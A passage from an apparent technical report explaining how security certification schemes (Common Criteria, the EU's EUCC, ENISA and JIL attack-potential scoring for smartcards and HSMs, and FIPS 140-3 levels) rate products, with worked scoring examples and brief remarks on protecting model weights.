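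The level names can mislead. A product can be certified "high" at AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers and has a threshold of 14. Resistance to High attack potential requires AVA_VAN.5 and a score of 25. A buyer who reads only the level cannot tell these two cases apart and has to look up the AVA_VAN grade. At "substantial", the threshold is 10, which is the score of an attack that takes one expert a month with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access.

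The developer cannot choose the level entirely freely. According to the European Commission, applicants should document how customers will use the product and the risks of that use, so that the assessing body can judge whether the level is suitable. The recitals of the regulation, which the Norwegian legal database Europalov reproduces, also rule out self-assessment, so every EUCC certificate needs an independent examination.

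Recognition outside Europe is much narrower. A 2014 revision lowered the international arrangement's general limit from EAL4 to EAL2 and kept EAL4 only for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, which an international group writes and the members endorse. If a French body certifies a chip at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, a Canadian agency may trust the whole result, but the arrangement obliges it to recognise only the part up to EAL2. That part includes AVA_VAN.2, which has a threshold of 10 points, compared with 25 for AVA_VAN.5. Within the EU, an EUCC certificate is valid in every member state at its full level.

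### The American preference for fixed tests

The United States relies on the specification-based approach, in which a detailed protection profile sets the tests. The security target must conform exactly to the profile. The tests are not scored, and a product passes them if it gives the expected results.

The approach addresses old complaints about the traditional method. FCW's *GAO* (2006), a trade-press report on a review by the US Government Accountability Office, quoted a Gartner analyst who said that certification was often too slow for defence and intelligence agencies. Kash (2007) argued in an editorial, *Faulty criteria*, that Common Criteria emphasised form over content and was too rigid to keep up with changing technology. Fixed tests should be quicker to run, but whether they are less rigid depends on how often the profiles are revised.

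The drawback is that a developer cannot show extra strength, because Common Criteria does not allow a security target that claims exact conformance to augment an EAL. A firewall maker that believes its product would survive an attacker with High potential cannot add AVA_VAN.5 to such an evaluation. It would need a separate evaluation under the traditional method, probably in another country.

The two approaches are also moving to the new edition at different speeds. Evaluations under the previous edition, version 3.1, generally had to start by the end of June 2024. However, *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the evaluation laboratory atsec, reports that exact-conformance evaluations have until 31 December 2026. Evaluations under the new edition may use profiles written for the old one until the end of 2027.

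### Who pays the laboratory and who decides

The laboratory's dependence on the developer's fee matters most when the two disagree about a score, because a single step on one scale can turn a failure into a pass. The attack that scores 23, for example, fails a product at AVA_VAN.5. If the developer persuades the evaluators that the documents they used were sensitive and not merely restricted, the points for knowledge rise from 3 to 7 and the total becomes 27. The product then passes, although the attack has not changed. A developer may be right to challenge a score, since only the developer knows how closely it guards a document, but the evaluators who judge the challenge work for a laboratory that would like to keep the developer as a customer.

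Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster, and they report that some laboratories complain of losing business because of their high standards. The system Ware envisaged did not have this problem, because the body responsible for protecting the information also controlled the tests. Under the Orange Book, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself.

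The usual reply is that the certification body makes the final decision and can reject the laboratory's scoring. Laboratories also need a licence, which they can lose if their work is poor. CCMB requires that another evaluator be able to repeat each penetration test, which gives the certification body something to check, although the test summary in the laboratory's report is meant only as an overview.

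Murdoch and colleagues doubt that the threat of losing a licence has much effect, since they knew of no laboratory that had lost one. The lack of cases could mean that the threat works so well that nobody has to carry it out, or that certification bodies are reluctant to use it. The complaints about lost business are more direct evidence of pressure on standards, but the article gives no figures for them.

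Their main example is the Ingenico i3300, a payment terminal that thieves could tap easily. Its vendor advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no certification body took part. The British banks' trade association, APACS, ran its own approval scheme and called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the work, and they were refused the report. The case partly supports defenders of the official scheme, because the missing step, certification, is the safeguard they rely on. It also shows that the difference between "evaluated" and "certified" means little to a shop or a bank customer.

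A government could remove the conflict by testing products itself, at least the most sensitive ones. In 2006, according to FCW, only government laboratories in the United States could test at EAL5 to EAL7. But FCW also reported that the American scheme had fewer experienced testers than before and was not replacing them. Murdoch and colleagues accept that moving to commercial laboratories made good economic sense. They suggest a more limited change for cases where other people depend on the result, in which the manufacturer could no longer freely choose the type of certification, its level and the laboratory. The EUCC partly does this for the level by requiring a risk analysis.

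The people who depend on the result often have no part in these arrangements. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in Anderson's security engineering textbook, points out that one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. Banks have asked courts to treat certification as evidence against customers who dispute a payment, but have often withheld the reports. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 both require reports to be published, which Murdoch and colleagues therefore consider a safeguard, because it lets a customer's expert look for the limits of an evaluation.

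Better data would help settle how serious the conflict is. The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2006 that the American scheme measure its effectiveness and collect figures on the flaws its testing found and the fixes that followed. A certification body could also record how often it overturns a laboratory's score, and whether some laboratories fail noticeably fewer products than others.

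## Scoring attacks on smartcards and secure hardware boxes

European laboratories use separate scoring tables for two kinds of hardware. One table covers smartcards and similar devices, meaning the security chips in bank cards, passports and SIM cards. The other covers what the EU scheme calls hardware devices with security boxes, whose electronics sit inside a protective case, such as HSMs, payment terminals and tachographs (which record a lorry driver's hours). With both tables, evaluators score the work of finding an attack and the work of repeating it separately, then add the two scores.

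### Finding an attack and repeating it

Identification covers all the work of developing an attack and proving that it works on the product, including building any special equipment. Exploitation means carrying out the same attack on another unit. ENISA tells evaluators to assume that a different attacker does this, using step-by-step instructions from whoever developed the attack.

The general method gives the two phases one combined score. ENISA scores them separately because organisations that rely on certificates need both figures to manage their risks. A bank that issues cards, for instance, wants to know how hard an attack is to discover and how hard it is to repeat once somebody has published a script.

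Instructions save more work on some factors than on others. Suppose an attack depends on hitting a chip with a laser pulse at a precise place and moment to cause a useful error. The developer of the attack may have to reverse-engineer the chip to find them, but anyone with the instructions can look them up. Points for time and expertise in exploitation therefore tend to reflect an easier job. Points for knowledge usually drop to zero in exploitation, because evaluators don't count information again if identification already required it. Equipment counts in both phases, since the new attacker also needs a laser.

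The sum is a reasonable measure of the effort the first theft takes. A thief who wants the keys in one particular HSM would practise on other units before attacking the target, and so would do the work of both phases. Each later theft takes only the exploitation effort, and the sum doesn't show what share of the total that is.

Two attacks on a chip can both score 23 and differ greatly in how easily others can repeat them. Identifying the first scores 21 points because an expert needs over a month, critical information, about fifty chips and specialised equipment. If a layman can follow the resulting instructions within an hour on ordinary equipment, exploitation adds only 2. The second attack scores 13 for identification, and exploitation adds 10 because each repetition takes a proficient person several days on specialised equipment. The chip gets the same rating in both cases, though the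 attack that a layman can repeat would do far more damage after publication. A buyer of millions of cards should ask the developer for the two subtotals.

The scoring assumes, as a worst case, that the second attacker gets complete instructions. ENISA concedes that this may be wrong when people attack for profit, since rival criminal groups would have to share their methods. Scores could then understate the effort, which is safer than overstating it. A greater weakness is that evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out in full, so a large part of the total can depend on their judgement of how good the instructions would be.

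### The two tables side by side

The table gives the points for identification and then exploitation from version 2 of both European documents (February 2025). The ENISA document covers smartcards, and the document for hardware boxes reproduces guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL). A dash means the factor or step does not exist in that document's table.

| Factor | Step | Smartcards | Boxes |
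|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | up to a day | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| | up to a week | 2 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| | up to a month | 3 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
| | over a month | 5 / 8 | 5 / 7 |
| | over four months | 6 / 10 | – |
| Expertise | layman | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | proficient | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| | expert | 5 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| | multiple experts | 7 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
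| | restricted | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| | sensitive | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| | critical | 6 / 5 | – |
| | Critical+ | 9 / not practical | – |
| Number of samples | fewer than 10 | 0 / 0 | – |
| | fewer than 30 | 1 / 2 | – |
| | fewer than 100 | 2 / 4 | – |
| | more than 100 | 3 / 6 | – |
| Type of sample | non-functional | – | 1 / 1 |
| | functional | – | 2 / 2 |
| | fully operational | – | 4 / 4 |
| Equipment | none | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
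| | standard | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| | specialised | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| | bespoke | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited | – | 0 / 0 |
| | easy (under an hour) | – | 1 / 1 |
| | moderate (under a day) | – | 2 / 3 |
| | difficult (a week or more) | – | 4 / 5 |
| Open samples or known secrets | public or not needed | 0 / – | – |
| | restricted | 2 / – | – |
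| | sensitive | 5 / – | – |
| | critical | 9 / – | – |

Band names mean different things in the general table and the hardware documents. In the general table, a band is named for the attack potential that the attack requires, so a score of 20 is in the High band even though a product with that score withstands attackers only up to Moderate. In the hardware documents, a band is named for the strongest attacker that the product withstands. The next table uses the hardware meaning for all three scales so that the thresholds line up with the grades of AVA_VAN.

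| Strongest attacker resisted | Smartcards | Boxes | General table | Highest AVA_VAN grade met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (no rating) | 0 to 15 | 0 to 13.5 | 0 to 9 | none |
| Basic | 16 to 20 | 14 to 15.5 | 10 to 13 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 to 24 | 16 to 24.5 | 14 to 19 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 | 25 to 34.5 | 20 to 24 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| High | 31 or more | 35 or more | 25 or more | AVA_VAN.5 |

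Totals from the two hardware tables therefore cannot be compared with each other. A chip with a total of 31 gets the highest grade, but a box with the same total does not. On the box scale, the Basic band covers only four values and the Moderate band covers twenty, so a small scoring error is much more likely to change the grade near the bottom of the scale.

The two tables treat access differently because attackers reach the products in different ways. Anyone can buy or steal a bank card and work on it at home for as long as they like, so ENISA drops the window of opportunity and counts chips instead. An HSM usually sits on its owner's premises, where a long visit increases the risk of getting caught, so JIL keeps the window of opportunity for boxes. JIL rates access for less than a day as moderate and access for a week or more as difficult, which leaves the evaluator to decide how to rate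 anything in between.

JIL also defines time more precisely, as hours of labour. A day has 8 hours, a week 40 and a month 180. When a machine runs unattended, evaluators divide its running time by three, because a computer can run 24 hours a day and a person works 8. Three days of unattended computing count as 24 hours of labour, which falls under "up to a week". The smartcard table has an extra step for attacks of more than four months, but evaluators may use it only when they can extrapolate the time from measurements.

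Both tables are binding in the EU scheme for certifications at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. The copies dated February 2025 are marked as drafts without legal force, which was true when ENISA published them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) then added version 2 of both documents to the scheme's list of applicable documents. The regulation was published on 9 December 2025 and entered into force on 29 December. The new versions apply to any certification, re-evaluation or reassessment started on or after that date. Laboratories already in the middle of an evaluation could keep using the earlier versions.

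### Equipment prices and guarded information

The general method describes standard, specialised and bespoke equipment in words, and ENISA adds price ranges for chips. Equipment is standard up to 10,000 euros, specialised between 10,000 and 200,000 euros, and bespoke above 200,000 euros. These limits apply to the purchase price of each machine, new or refurbished, not to the cost of the attack. They are a guide rather than a strict rule, because a cheap machine may be hard to obtain and an expensive one may be easy to rent.

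A high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment and a high-end laser workstation as specialised. A focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale, is specialised in its cheaper versions and bespoke in its high-end ones. Clearly different specialised test benches together still count as bespoke, as under the general rule. However, benches for side-channel attacks and for fault attacks (which force a device into errors) are too similar for that, so needing both adds only 1 point.

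For hardware boxes, JIL classifies attack equipment using a list of tools and sets no price limits. The list puts every focused ion beam system in the specialised category, so a top-range machine scores 3 for identification in an attack on an HSM and 5 in an attack on a chip. JIL also warns that bespoke equipment may have to count as specialised if an attacker can rent it. This makes sense given the attacker's budget, but a new rental service can therefore lower a product's score by 2 points in each phase.

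The smartcard table has a grade for design information above critical, which ENISA calls Critical+. Only a few individuals with a strict need for it know Critical+ information, whereas whole teams may know critical information. The general method uses "critical" for both, but its definition (known to a few individuals) is closer to Critical+. Part of the reason for the extra grade is that the design data of a modern chip fill huge databases that only the developer's own tools can read. An insider would need so much time to copy the useful parts that the developer would probably notice. This information should normally stay on the developer's premises, and evaluators have to go there to see it.

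In the identification phase, critical+ information scores 9 points and critical information scores 6. A developer can therefore gain 3 points by restricting access to a document, without changing the chip. To limit abuse, ENISA requires an audit of the developer's sites before evaluators accept information as sensitive or critical.

### Scoring the samples

For chips, evaluators count the units an attacker uses up or has to measure. For boxes, the JIL score depends on the kind of unit. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware but lets the attacker study how the case and its sensors fit together. A functional sample runs the final firmware but has no real keys. A fully operational sample is ready for service and scores highest because it is the hardest to get.

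Needing more than one unit multiplies the points by 1.5 for two units, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten and 5 for more than ten, which is why the bands for boxes contain half points. Evaluators must also check whether using better samples would lower the total. In JIL's example, two non-functional and two functional units score 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Four functional units would also work and score 2 × 2 = 4, so the attack gets 4.

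The smartcard table has a separate factor for special units that laboratories get from the developer. An open sample lets the evaluator run any test software or switch off protections that would be active in the finished product. A sample with known secrets contains a key that the evaluator already knows or can set. These units save a lot of time. For example, an evaluator can search an open sample for weak spots without triggering a defence that destroys the chip. Some side-channel attacks also need a chip with a known key to train a statistical model of how the chip's power use depends on the key.

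An ordinary attacker doesn't have these samples but might steal one or bribe somebody for it. ENISA therefore requires two calculations, one without the special sample and one with it, and the second adds points for how closely the developer guards the sample. The lower total counts. Suppose an expert with restricted documents and specialised equipment would need over a month and more than a hundred chips. Identification scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for documents, 3 for chips and 3 for equipment, a total of 18. With an open sample that the developer treats as sensitive, the expert needs a few days and a handful of chips. Time drops to 2 and chips to 0, but the sample adds 5, which gives 17, the total evaluators use. ENISA expects the two results to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't.

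Some attacks would be impossible without the special sample. Such an attack doesn't count against the product if the public can't get the sample and the developer formally states that devices in the field lack the function the evaluators used. Because this relies heavily on the developer's word, the developer must also analyse whether a "sibling product" sold elsewhere, with a similar design but fewer protections, could be used instead. If anyone can buy the sibling, the sample scores at most 2 points.

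### When an attack is not practical

Several steps in the smartcard scale are marked "not practical" instead of being given a number, meaning that the attack would be of no use to an attacker. A single such entry gives the attack a High rating, whatever the other factors add up to. The product then counts as resistant to that attack even at AVA_VAN.5, so whether it is certified can depend on how "not practical" is defined.

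ENISA gives two examples of how to judge the time an attack takes. If each card in an online payment system holds only its own keys, and the operator blocks them within days of a reported loss, an attack that needs a week to extract the keys is not practical. If the card holds keys that the whole system shares, the attack can be worthwhile even after a year of work, because blocking one card doesn't help. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time before an issuer replaces a generation of cards, but it prefers a judgement for each attack scenario.

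The limit on samples depends on n, the number of units the developer expects to make. Identification stops being practical at 2,000 samples or n ÷ (1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower. Exploitation stops being practical at 500 samples or n ÷ (1 + (log n)³), whichever is lower. For a run of 20,000 chips, ENISA calculates limits of 1,025 and 248, which match the formulas only if the logarithm is base ten. Above about 55,000 units, both fixed limits apply.

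The sample limits are much lower for small production runs. If a developer makes only 1,000 units, the formulas give 100 samples for identification and 35 for exploitation. An attack that ruins 40 of these chips for every success would be rated "not practical" to repeat, and the chip would pass. That rating is reasonable for a thief who has to collect the units one by one, but less so for an attacker who can intercept a whole delivery.

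The attack on the online card is impractical only if customers report losses and the operator reacts within days, neither of which depends on the chip. As with assumptions about guarded rooms, the certificate holder's customers have to ensure that both happen.

### When every unit shares a key

Evaluators award no exploitation points if the identification phase has already revealed a master key shared by all units. ENISA derives this from the definition of exploitation, under which the second attacker receives everything the first one wrote down. That includes the key, so the second attacker doesn't need to attack another unit.

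Whether chips share a key can change the result by several grades. Suppose an expert needs over a month, sensitive information, about twenty chips and specialised equipment to read a key from a chip's memory. Identification scores 5 + 5 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 18. If every chip has its own key, reading the next one takes three weeks of another expert's time and similar equipment, which adds 6 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 14. The total of 32 is enough for AVA_VAN.5. If all the chips share the key, the total stays at 18 and the product meets only AVA_VAN.2.

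Few attacks could reach 31 on identification alone. One that takes more than four months, experts in several fields, critical information, over a hundred chips and several bespoke machines scores 6 + 7 + 6 + 3 + 7 = 29. It would need more points to reach the threshold, for instance for requiring Critical+ information. A developer who wants AVA_VAN.5 therefore has a strong reason to give each chip its own key. The rule also matters for model weights, which are the same on every machine that runs the model.

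The rule conflicts with ENISA's instruction that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate. If a single expert reads a shared key from a few chips with one bespoke machine and sensitive information, identification scores 5 + 5 + 4 + 0 + 5 = 19, below the 25 points needed for Moderate. ENISA does not say which takes priority, so the certification body would have to decide whether such a chip passes AVA_VAN.4.

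JIL has no master key rule for boxes. Its evaluators also assume that one attacker can pass instructions to the next, so the same logic ought to apply to a group of HSMs that hold copies of one key. Without a written rule, however, a laboratory could score the break-in to the second HSM as if the attacker did not already have the key from the first.

### An attack on an HSM, scored

Suppose a developer wants to certify an HSM at AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators find that they can cut through the case with a computer-controlled milling machine, avoid the fine wire mesh that would trigger zeroisation, and tap a circuit-board line that carries an unencrypted key.

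Developing the attack takes an expert more than 180 hours, which is over a month by JIL's definition. The expert uses a functional specification that the vendor supplies on request to registered recipients, so the information is restricted. The work also takes two functional samples, which score 2 × 1.5 = 3. Access is unlimited because the expert owns both units and runs no risk of being caught. The attack on the real target takes an expert up to a day and requires the milling machine. The target is a fully operational unit on its owner's premises, and the attacker needs to be alone with it for several hours.

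| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over a month: 5 | up to a day: 2 |
| Expertise | expert: 2 | expert: 3 |
| Knowledge | restricted: 2 | nothing new: 0 |
| Samples | two functional units: 3 | one operational unit: 4 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | moderate: 3 |
| Subtotal | 15 | 16 |

The sum of 31 is in the Moderate band for boxes. The HSM therefore meets AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5, which requires 35. The developer could redesign the case, or accept the lower grade and leave the attack as a residual vulnerability.

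Small changes to the exploitation phase would alter the verdict in either direction. If the attack ruined two HSMs for every one it opened, the attacker would need three operational units, which score 4 × 2 = 8. The total would be 35, and the HSM would pass AVA_VAN.5. If instead a proficient attacker could carry out the attack in under an hour with a standard drill, exploitation would score 0 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8. The total would then be 23, and the HSM would fail AVA_VAN.4 as well. The evaluators have to estimate how good the attack instructions will be, and here that estimate affects more than half of the points.

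If developing this attack took six weeks, it would score 15 for identification and 11 for exploitation on the smartcard table, a total of 26. On the general table it would score 7 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for access and 4 for equipment, a total of 21. The totals from the three tables differ, but each meets AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5.

The tables no longer agree if the development takes seven months. The general table then gives 19 points for time and a total of 33, which passes AVA_VAN.5. The box table has no step beyond "over a month", so its total stays at 31, and the smartcard total rises by 1 at most. The hardware tables are therefore stricter about attacks that mainly require long research. That seems right for products that many people want to break, because only one of them has to do the research.

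JIL gives evaluators of HSMs little help with attacks that don't involve the case. It describes many physical attacks, from softening the glue of a seal with a hairdryer to disabling the memory-erasing circuit with a shaped explosive charge. The only other attacks in its annex on HSMs are listening to a keypad with a hidden microphone and picking up electromagnetic emissions with an antenna, and it doesn't assign points to either. JIL leaves advice on rating software attacks and attacks on random number generators to later revisions. This is a serious gap because an HSM on a company network receives commands from other computers all day.

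### Schemes that borrow the tables

Other certification schemes have adapted the hardware method, mainly to make it cheaper or to use it for software. PSA Certified, which covers the chips in small internet-connected devices, did both. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) uses the point values of the smartcard table but omits the factor for open samples. GlobalPlatform considers that factor inapplicable, apparently because the scheme assumes that attackers can get chips before anyone has loaded keys onto them. A vendor that ships only locked chips may argue for extra points.

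PSA Certified laboratories work to a fixed time budget because makers of cheap devices could hardly pay for the three months of testing that ENISA expects for a new smartcard chip at AVA_VAN.5. The rating still depends on the attack path with the lowest score. If that path is too slow to test, the laboratory may try a quicker one that requires more skill or better tools, and then work out a score for the slow path. This saves money but makes the result depend more on extrapolation.

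EN 17640, a European standard from October 2022, makes fixed-time evaluation available to any scheme. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* explains that the standard Common Criteria method is not designed for a set number of days. Under EN 17640, the people who run a scheme choose the tasks and the number of days for each, and a mandatory annex tells evaluators how to calculate attack potential. One aim is to reduce the burden on manufacturers, even if laboratories and certification bodies have to do more. However, evaluators may run out of time before they find the lowest-scoring attack, which makes the product's score too high.

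The hardware tables may also be used more widely because of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A draft standard for smartcard platforms, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), requires AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. *CRA Standards Unlocked* (Loiseaux, 2026) proposes reusing the EU scheme's protection profiles and assessment methods for hardware boxes. If both plans go ahead, evaluators would use the tables to help decide whether products meet a legal requirement, as well as whether they earn voluntary certificates.

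The hardware method is hardest to apply to software, and O'Donoghue's May 2026 presentation gives reasons why the smartcard version fits it badly. Smartcards often contain a symmetric key (one that both encrypts and decrypts) that many cards share, so losing it is catastrophic for a whole class of devices. For phones and similar devices, which usually have individual keys, the catastrophe is an attack that spreads easily to other devices. Their owners also worry more about remote attacks than physical ones. The number of samples then matters little, because a remote attacker doesn't destroy any chips. Removing a chip's package, which can add points in the smartcard table, is equally irrelevant.

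Some of the remaining factors need new definitions. O'Donoghue separates general skill in analysing software from experience with a particular developer's products, which is different from access to confidential documents. He also asks whether a rating should reflect conditions the attack depends on, such as a victim having to open a file. These conditions make an attack less likely to succeed but don't increase the work it requires. He lists AI agents as a new consideration for the time factor.

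His group's proposal has three levels of resistance. At the lowest, a product withstands attackers who know little about it, use public tools for a limited time and find obvious flaws. The middle level assumes attackers with significant expertise and home-made tools, but limited time. At the highest, attackers have high expertise and plenty of time, and find flaws that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal. The group also wants a way to handle flaws when evaluators can't show whether anyone could exploit them. In May 2026 all of this was still being planned.

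## The four FIPS 140 levels and how a module is tested

The vendor of a cryptographic module picks one of the four FIPS 140 levels, and the laboratory checks the module against that level's requirements instead of scoring attacks.

SafeLogic, a company that sells validated software, points out that encryption is equally strong at all four levels. Without the key, a file encrypted by a Level 1 program is as hard to read as one encrypted by a Level 4 device. The levels differ mainly in how well the module guards the key.

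### Eleven areas of requirements

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which divides them into eleven areas:

- Module specification: what the module consists of and which algorithms it uses.
- Interfaces: the ports and commands through which data enters and leaves.
- Roles, services and authentication: what each kind of operator may do, and how the module recognises them.
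- Software and firmware security: checks that nobody has altered the code.
- Operating environment: the operating system on which the module's software runs.
- Physical security: the case, its seals and its sensors.
- Non-invasive security: protection against leaks through side channels such as power use or timing.
- Sensitive security parameter management: the handling of keys, passwords and similar values from creation to erasure.
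- Self-tests: checks the module runs on itself, for instance before it first uses an algorithm.
- Life-cycle assurance: development, the vendor's own testing, delivery and disposal.
- Mitigation of other attacks: any protection the vendor claims beyond the other ten areas.

The next table covers the four areas that matter most to someone who wants to steal a key. It combines a one-page overview with the *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), both by atsec, which also tests modules for FIPS 140.

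| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | production-grade parts | opaque case or coating that shows signs of tampering | strong case or coating; barriers to probing; a response when someone opens a cover or door; sensors or tests for abnormal voltage and temperature | an envelope that detects and responds to tampering; sensors for abnormal voltage and temperature; protection against induced faults |
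| Operator authentication | none required | by role or by individual | by individual | by individual, with more than one factor |
| Operating environment | may be an ordinary operating system | an ordinary operating system needs access control and an audit log | no ordinary operating system | no ordinary operating system |
| Handling of secrets | operators may enter keys by hand unencrypted, and may erase them by following a procedure | as Level 1, but the module signals when erasure is complete | keys entered by hand must be encrypted, go through a trusted channel or arrive in separate parts | as Level 3; entry in parts needs multi-factor authentication, and full erasure returns the module to its factory state |

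With role-based authentication, the module checks only whether someone may act in a role, such as administrator. Three administrators can share one password, so the module can't identify which of them exported a key. From Level 3, each person needs their own login. Entering a key in separate parts, called split knowledge in the standard, adds further protection against insiders because no one person sees the whole key.

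The check on the module's own code also gets stricter at higher levels. At Level 1, the module may compare its software with a stored hash, a short fingerprint of the code. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker who can change the software can probably change the stored hash too. Level 2 requires a digital signature or a fingerprint made with a secret key, and Levels 3 and 4 require a signature.

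In 2020 atsec counted the test steps a laboratory must complete and found 366 at Level 1, 454 at Level 2, 480 at Level 3 and 501 at Level 4. Level 4 therefore has only 37 per cent more steps than Level 1. Much of the increase is in physical security, which goes from 14 steps to 77. The count understates the difference in work, because some steps consist of reading a document and others involve damaging an expensive device.

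### Seals, sensors and erasure

Tamper evidence, which starts at Level 2, means that an attack on the case leaves visible traces. Vendors use coatings, seals that break when lifted, or pick-resistant locks on removable covers. These measures help only if somebody inspects the device before trusting it again, and they don't stop a thief from extracting the keys from a stolen device.

Tamper response starts at Level 3. When a switch or sensor detects an open cover, the device zeroises its unprotected keys before the intruder can reach them. This has to work while the device is unplugged, so HSMs usually contain a battery.

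At Level 3, only opening a door or cover has to trigger the erasure, and the rest of the case just has to be strong. An attacker who mills through the side of the case may therefore not set it off. Level 4 requires an envelope around the module that detects attempts to get in from any direction. The fine wire mesh in the HSM scored earlier is one such envelope.

Attackers can also change a module's temperature or voltage without opening its case. Extreme cold can make memory chips hold their contents for a while after the power goes off, which gives an attacker time to read them. A sudden drop in voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, perhaps the one that checks a password. Level 3 lets the vendor choose between environmental failure protection, where sensors trigger the module to shut down or erase its keys in abnormal conditions, and environmental failure testing, where the laboratory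 confirms that such conditions don't compromise the module's security. Level 4 requires environmental failure protection, along with protection against faults that an attacker deliberately causes.

A typical Level 1 product is a software library, such as the Go Cryptographic Module, which provides encryption to programs written in Go. A typical Level 2 product is a router or firewall with seals over its screws. HSMs are usually Level 3. The Luna T7, an HSM from Thales's American subsidiary, reached that level in 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. Level 4 products are rare. The best known are IBM's cryptographic cards for mainframes and servers, several generations of which reached Level 4 under earlier versions of the standard. IBM's newest card, the 4770, was still under review in November 2026.

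### The overall level

A module gets a separate level in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these. If an HSM meets Level 4 for its case but identifies operators only by role, its overall level is 2. Areas that don't apply to the module are ignored.

A module can therefore be stronger in one area than its overall level suggests. NIST's list of modules under review shows that Apple submitted the part of its processors that stores keys as "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The physical security level would matter to a buyer worried about stolen laptops. Certificates list such exceptions below the overall level.

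Software cannot be validated above Level 2. An ordinary computer lets its administrator install other programs, which may be able to read the memory where the module keeps its keys. ISO/IEC 19790 calls such an environment modifiable and sets requirements for it at Levels 1 and 2 only. atsec counts 10 test steps for the operating environment at Level 1, 50 at Level 2 and none above that. Many vendors don't try for Level 2, which depends on access controls and an audit log in the operating system. The Go library is at Level 1, and so are the two software modules that Apple had under review in November.

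On paper, FIPS 140-2 let software qualify at Levels 3 and 4 if the underlying operating system had a suitable Common Criteria evaluation, and it had 32 test steps for the operating environment at each of those levels. FIPS 140-3 dropped that route, but it no longer limits hybrid modules, which combine hardware with separate software, to Level 1, according to *FIPS 140-3 Certification*, a guide from the consultancy Corsec.

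### From boundary to certificate

A validation starts with the vendor defining the module's boundary. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) lists what NIST adds to the international test procedures, and much of it concerns this boundary. For hardware, the vendor supplies a block diagram of the processors, memories and connections. The tester checks that the diagram marks the boundary and labels each connecting line with the kind of information it carries. For firmware, the boundary includes the program files and the copy of them that runs in memory.

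Vendors like small module boundaries because there is less to test and less to revalidate after a change. Thales builds the Luna T7, a single module validated under certificate 5450, into an expansion card, a network appliance, a cloud service and a key-management product. The certificate covers none of the surrounding parts. This matters for model weights because an HSM can hold the key to an encrypted weight file and never release it, while the decrypted weights sit in the memory of ordinary servers outside the boundary.

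Algorithm tests come next, under a separate NIST programme. The vendor runs NIST's test inputs through its implementation of each algorithm and returns the outputs for comparison. A correct implementation gets a validation number, which later appears on the module's certificate. For example, the Go certificate lists A8028 beside its entries for AES, the standard encryption algorithm. These tests check whether the module computes the right answers, but not whether it leaks the key while computing them.

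The laboratory then works through its test steps. According to Lawlor (2025), president of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, even Level 1 testing requires the vendor to supply design documents, a description and samples of the module's source of randomness, help with testing, and source code for review. Schaffer's document requires testers to report more than a yes or no. For each document check, they must cite and summarise the vendor's document. For each practical test, they must describe the method and tools and report the results.

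Keys are most exposed while a module generates them, accepts them by hand or erases them, so its data output must be disconnected from those processes. The vendor explains how the design achieves this, and the tester verifies that it does.

The laboratory sends its report and a draft certificate to the joint American and Canadian validation programme. The programme's reviewers return comments, and the laboratory answers them, often after consulting the vendor. This exchange may repeat several times. Once the reviewers have no more comments, NIST finalises and publishes the certificate.

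Certificate 5581, for the Go module, lists the overall level, the exceptions, the approved algorithms and an expiry date of 12 November 2031, five years after issue. NIST also attaches a caveat that limits the certificate to the module's approved mode and gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside. If a program loads a weak key, the module will use it, and the certificate will remain valid.

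Each certificate comes with a public document called the security policy, which sets out the rules under which the module must operate. ISO/IEC also expect it to outline the module's strengths and limitations. The vendor has to follow a fixed list of contents in a fixed order, which makes policies easy to compare. The policy also names the systems on which the laboratory ran the module. Its closest match in Common Criteria is the security target, but a FIPS security policy reads more like an operating manual.

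Those names matter for software. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, warns that a company that runs a validated library on a different operating-system kernel has left the tested configuration. The programme's rules let the vendor or user affirm, without laboratory testing, that the library still works properly there.

### How long it takes

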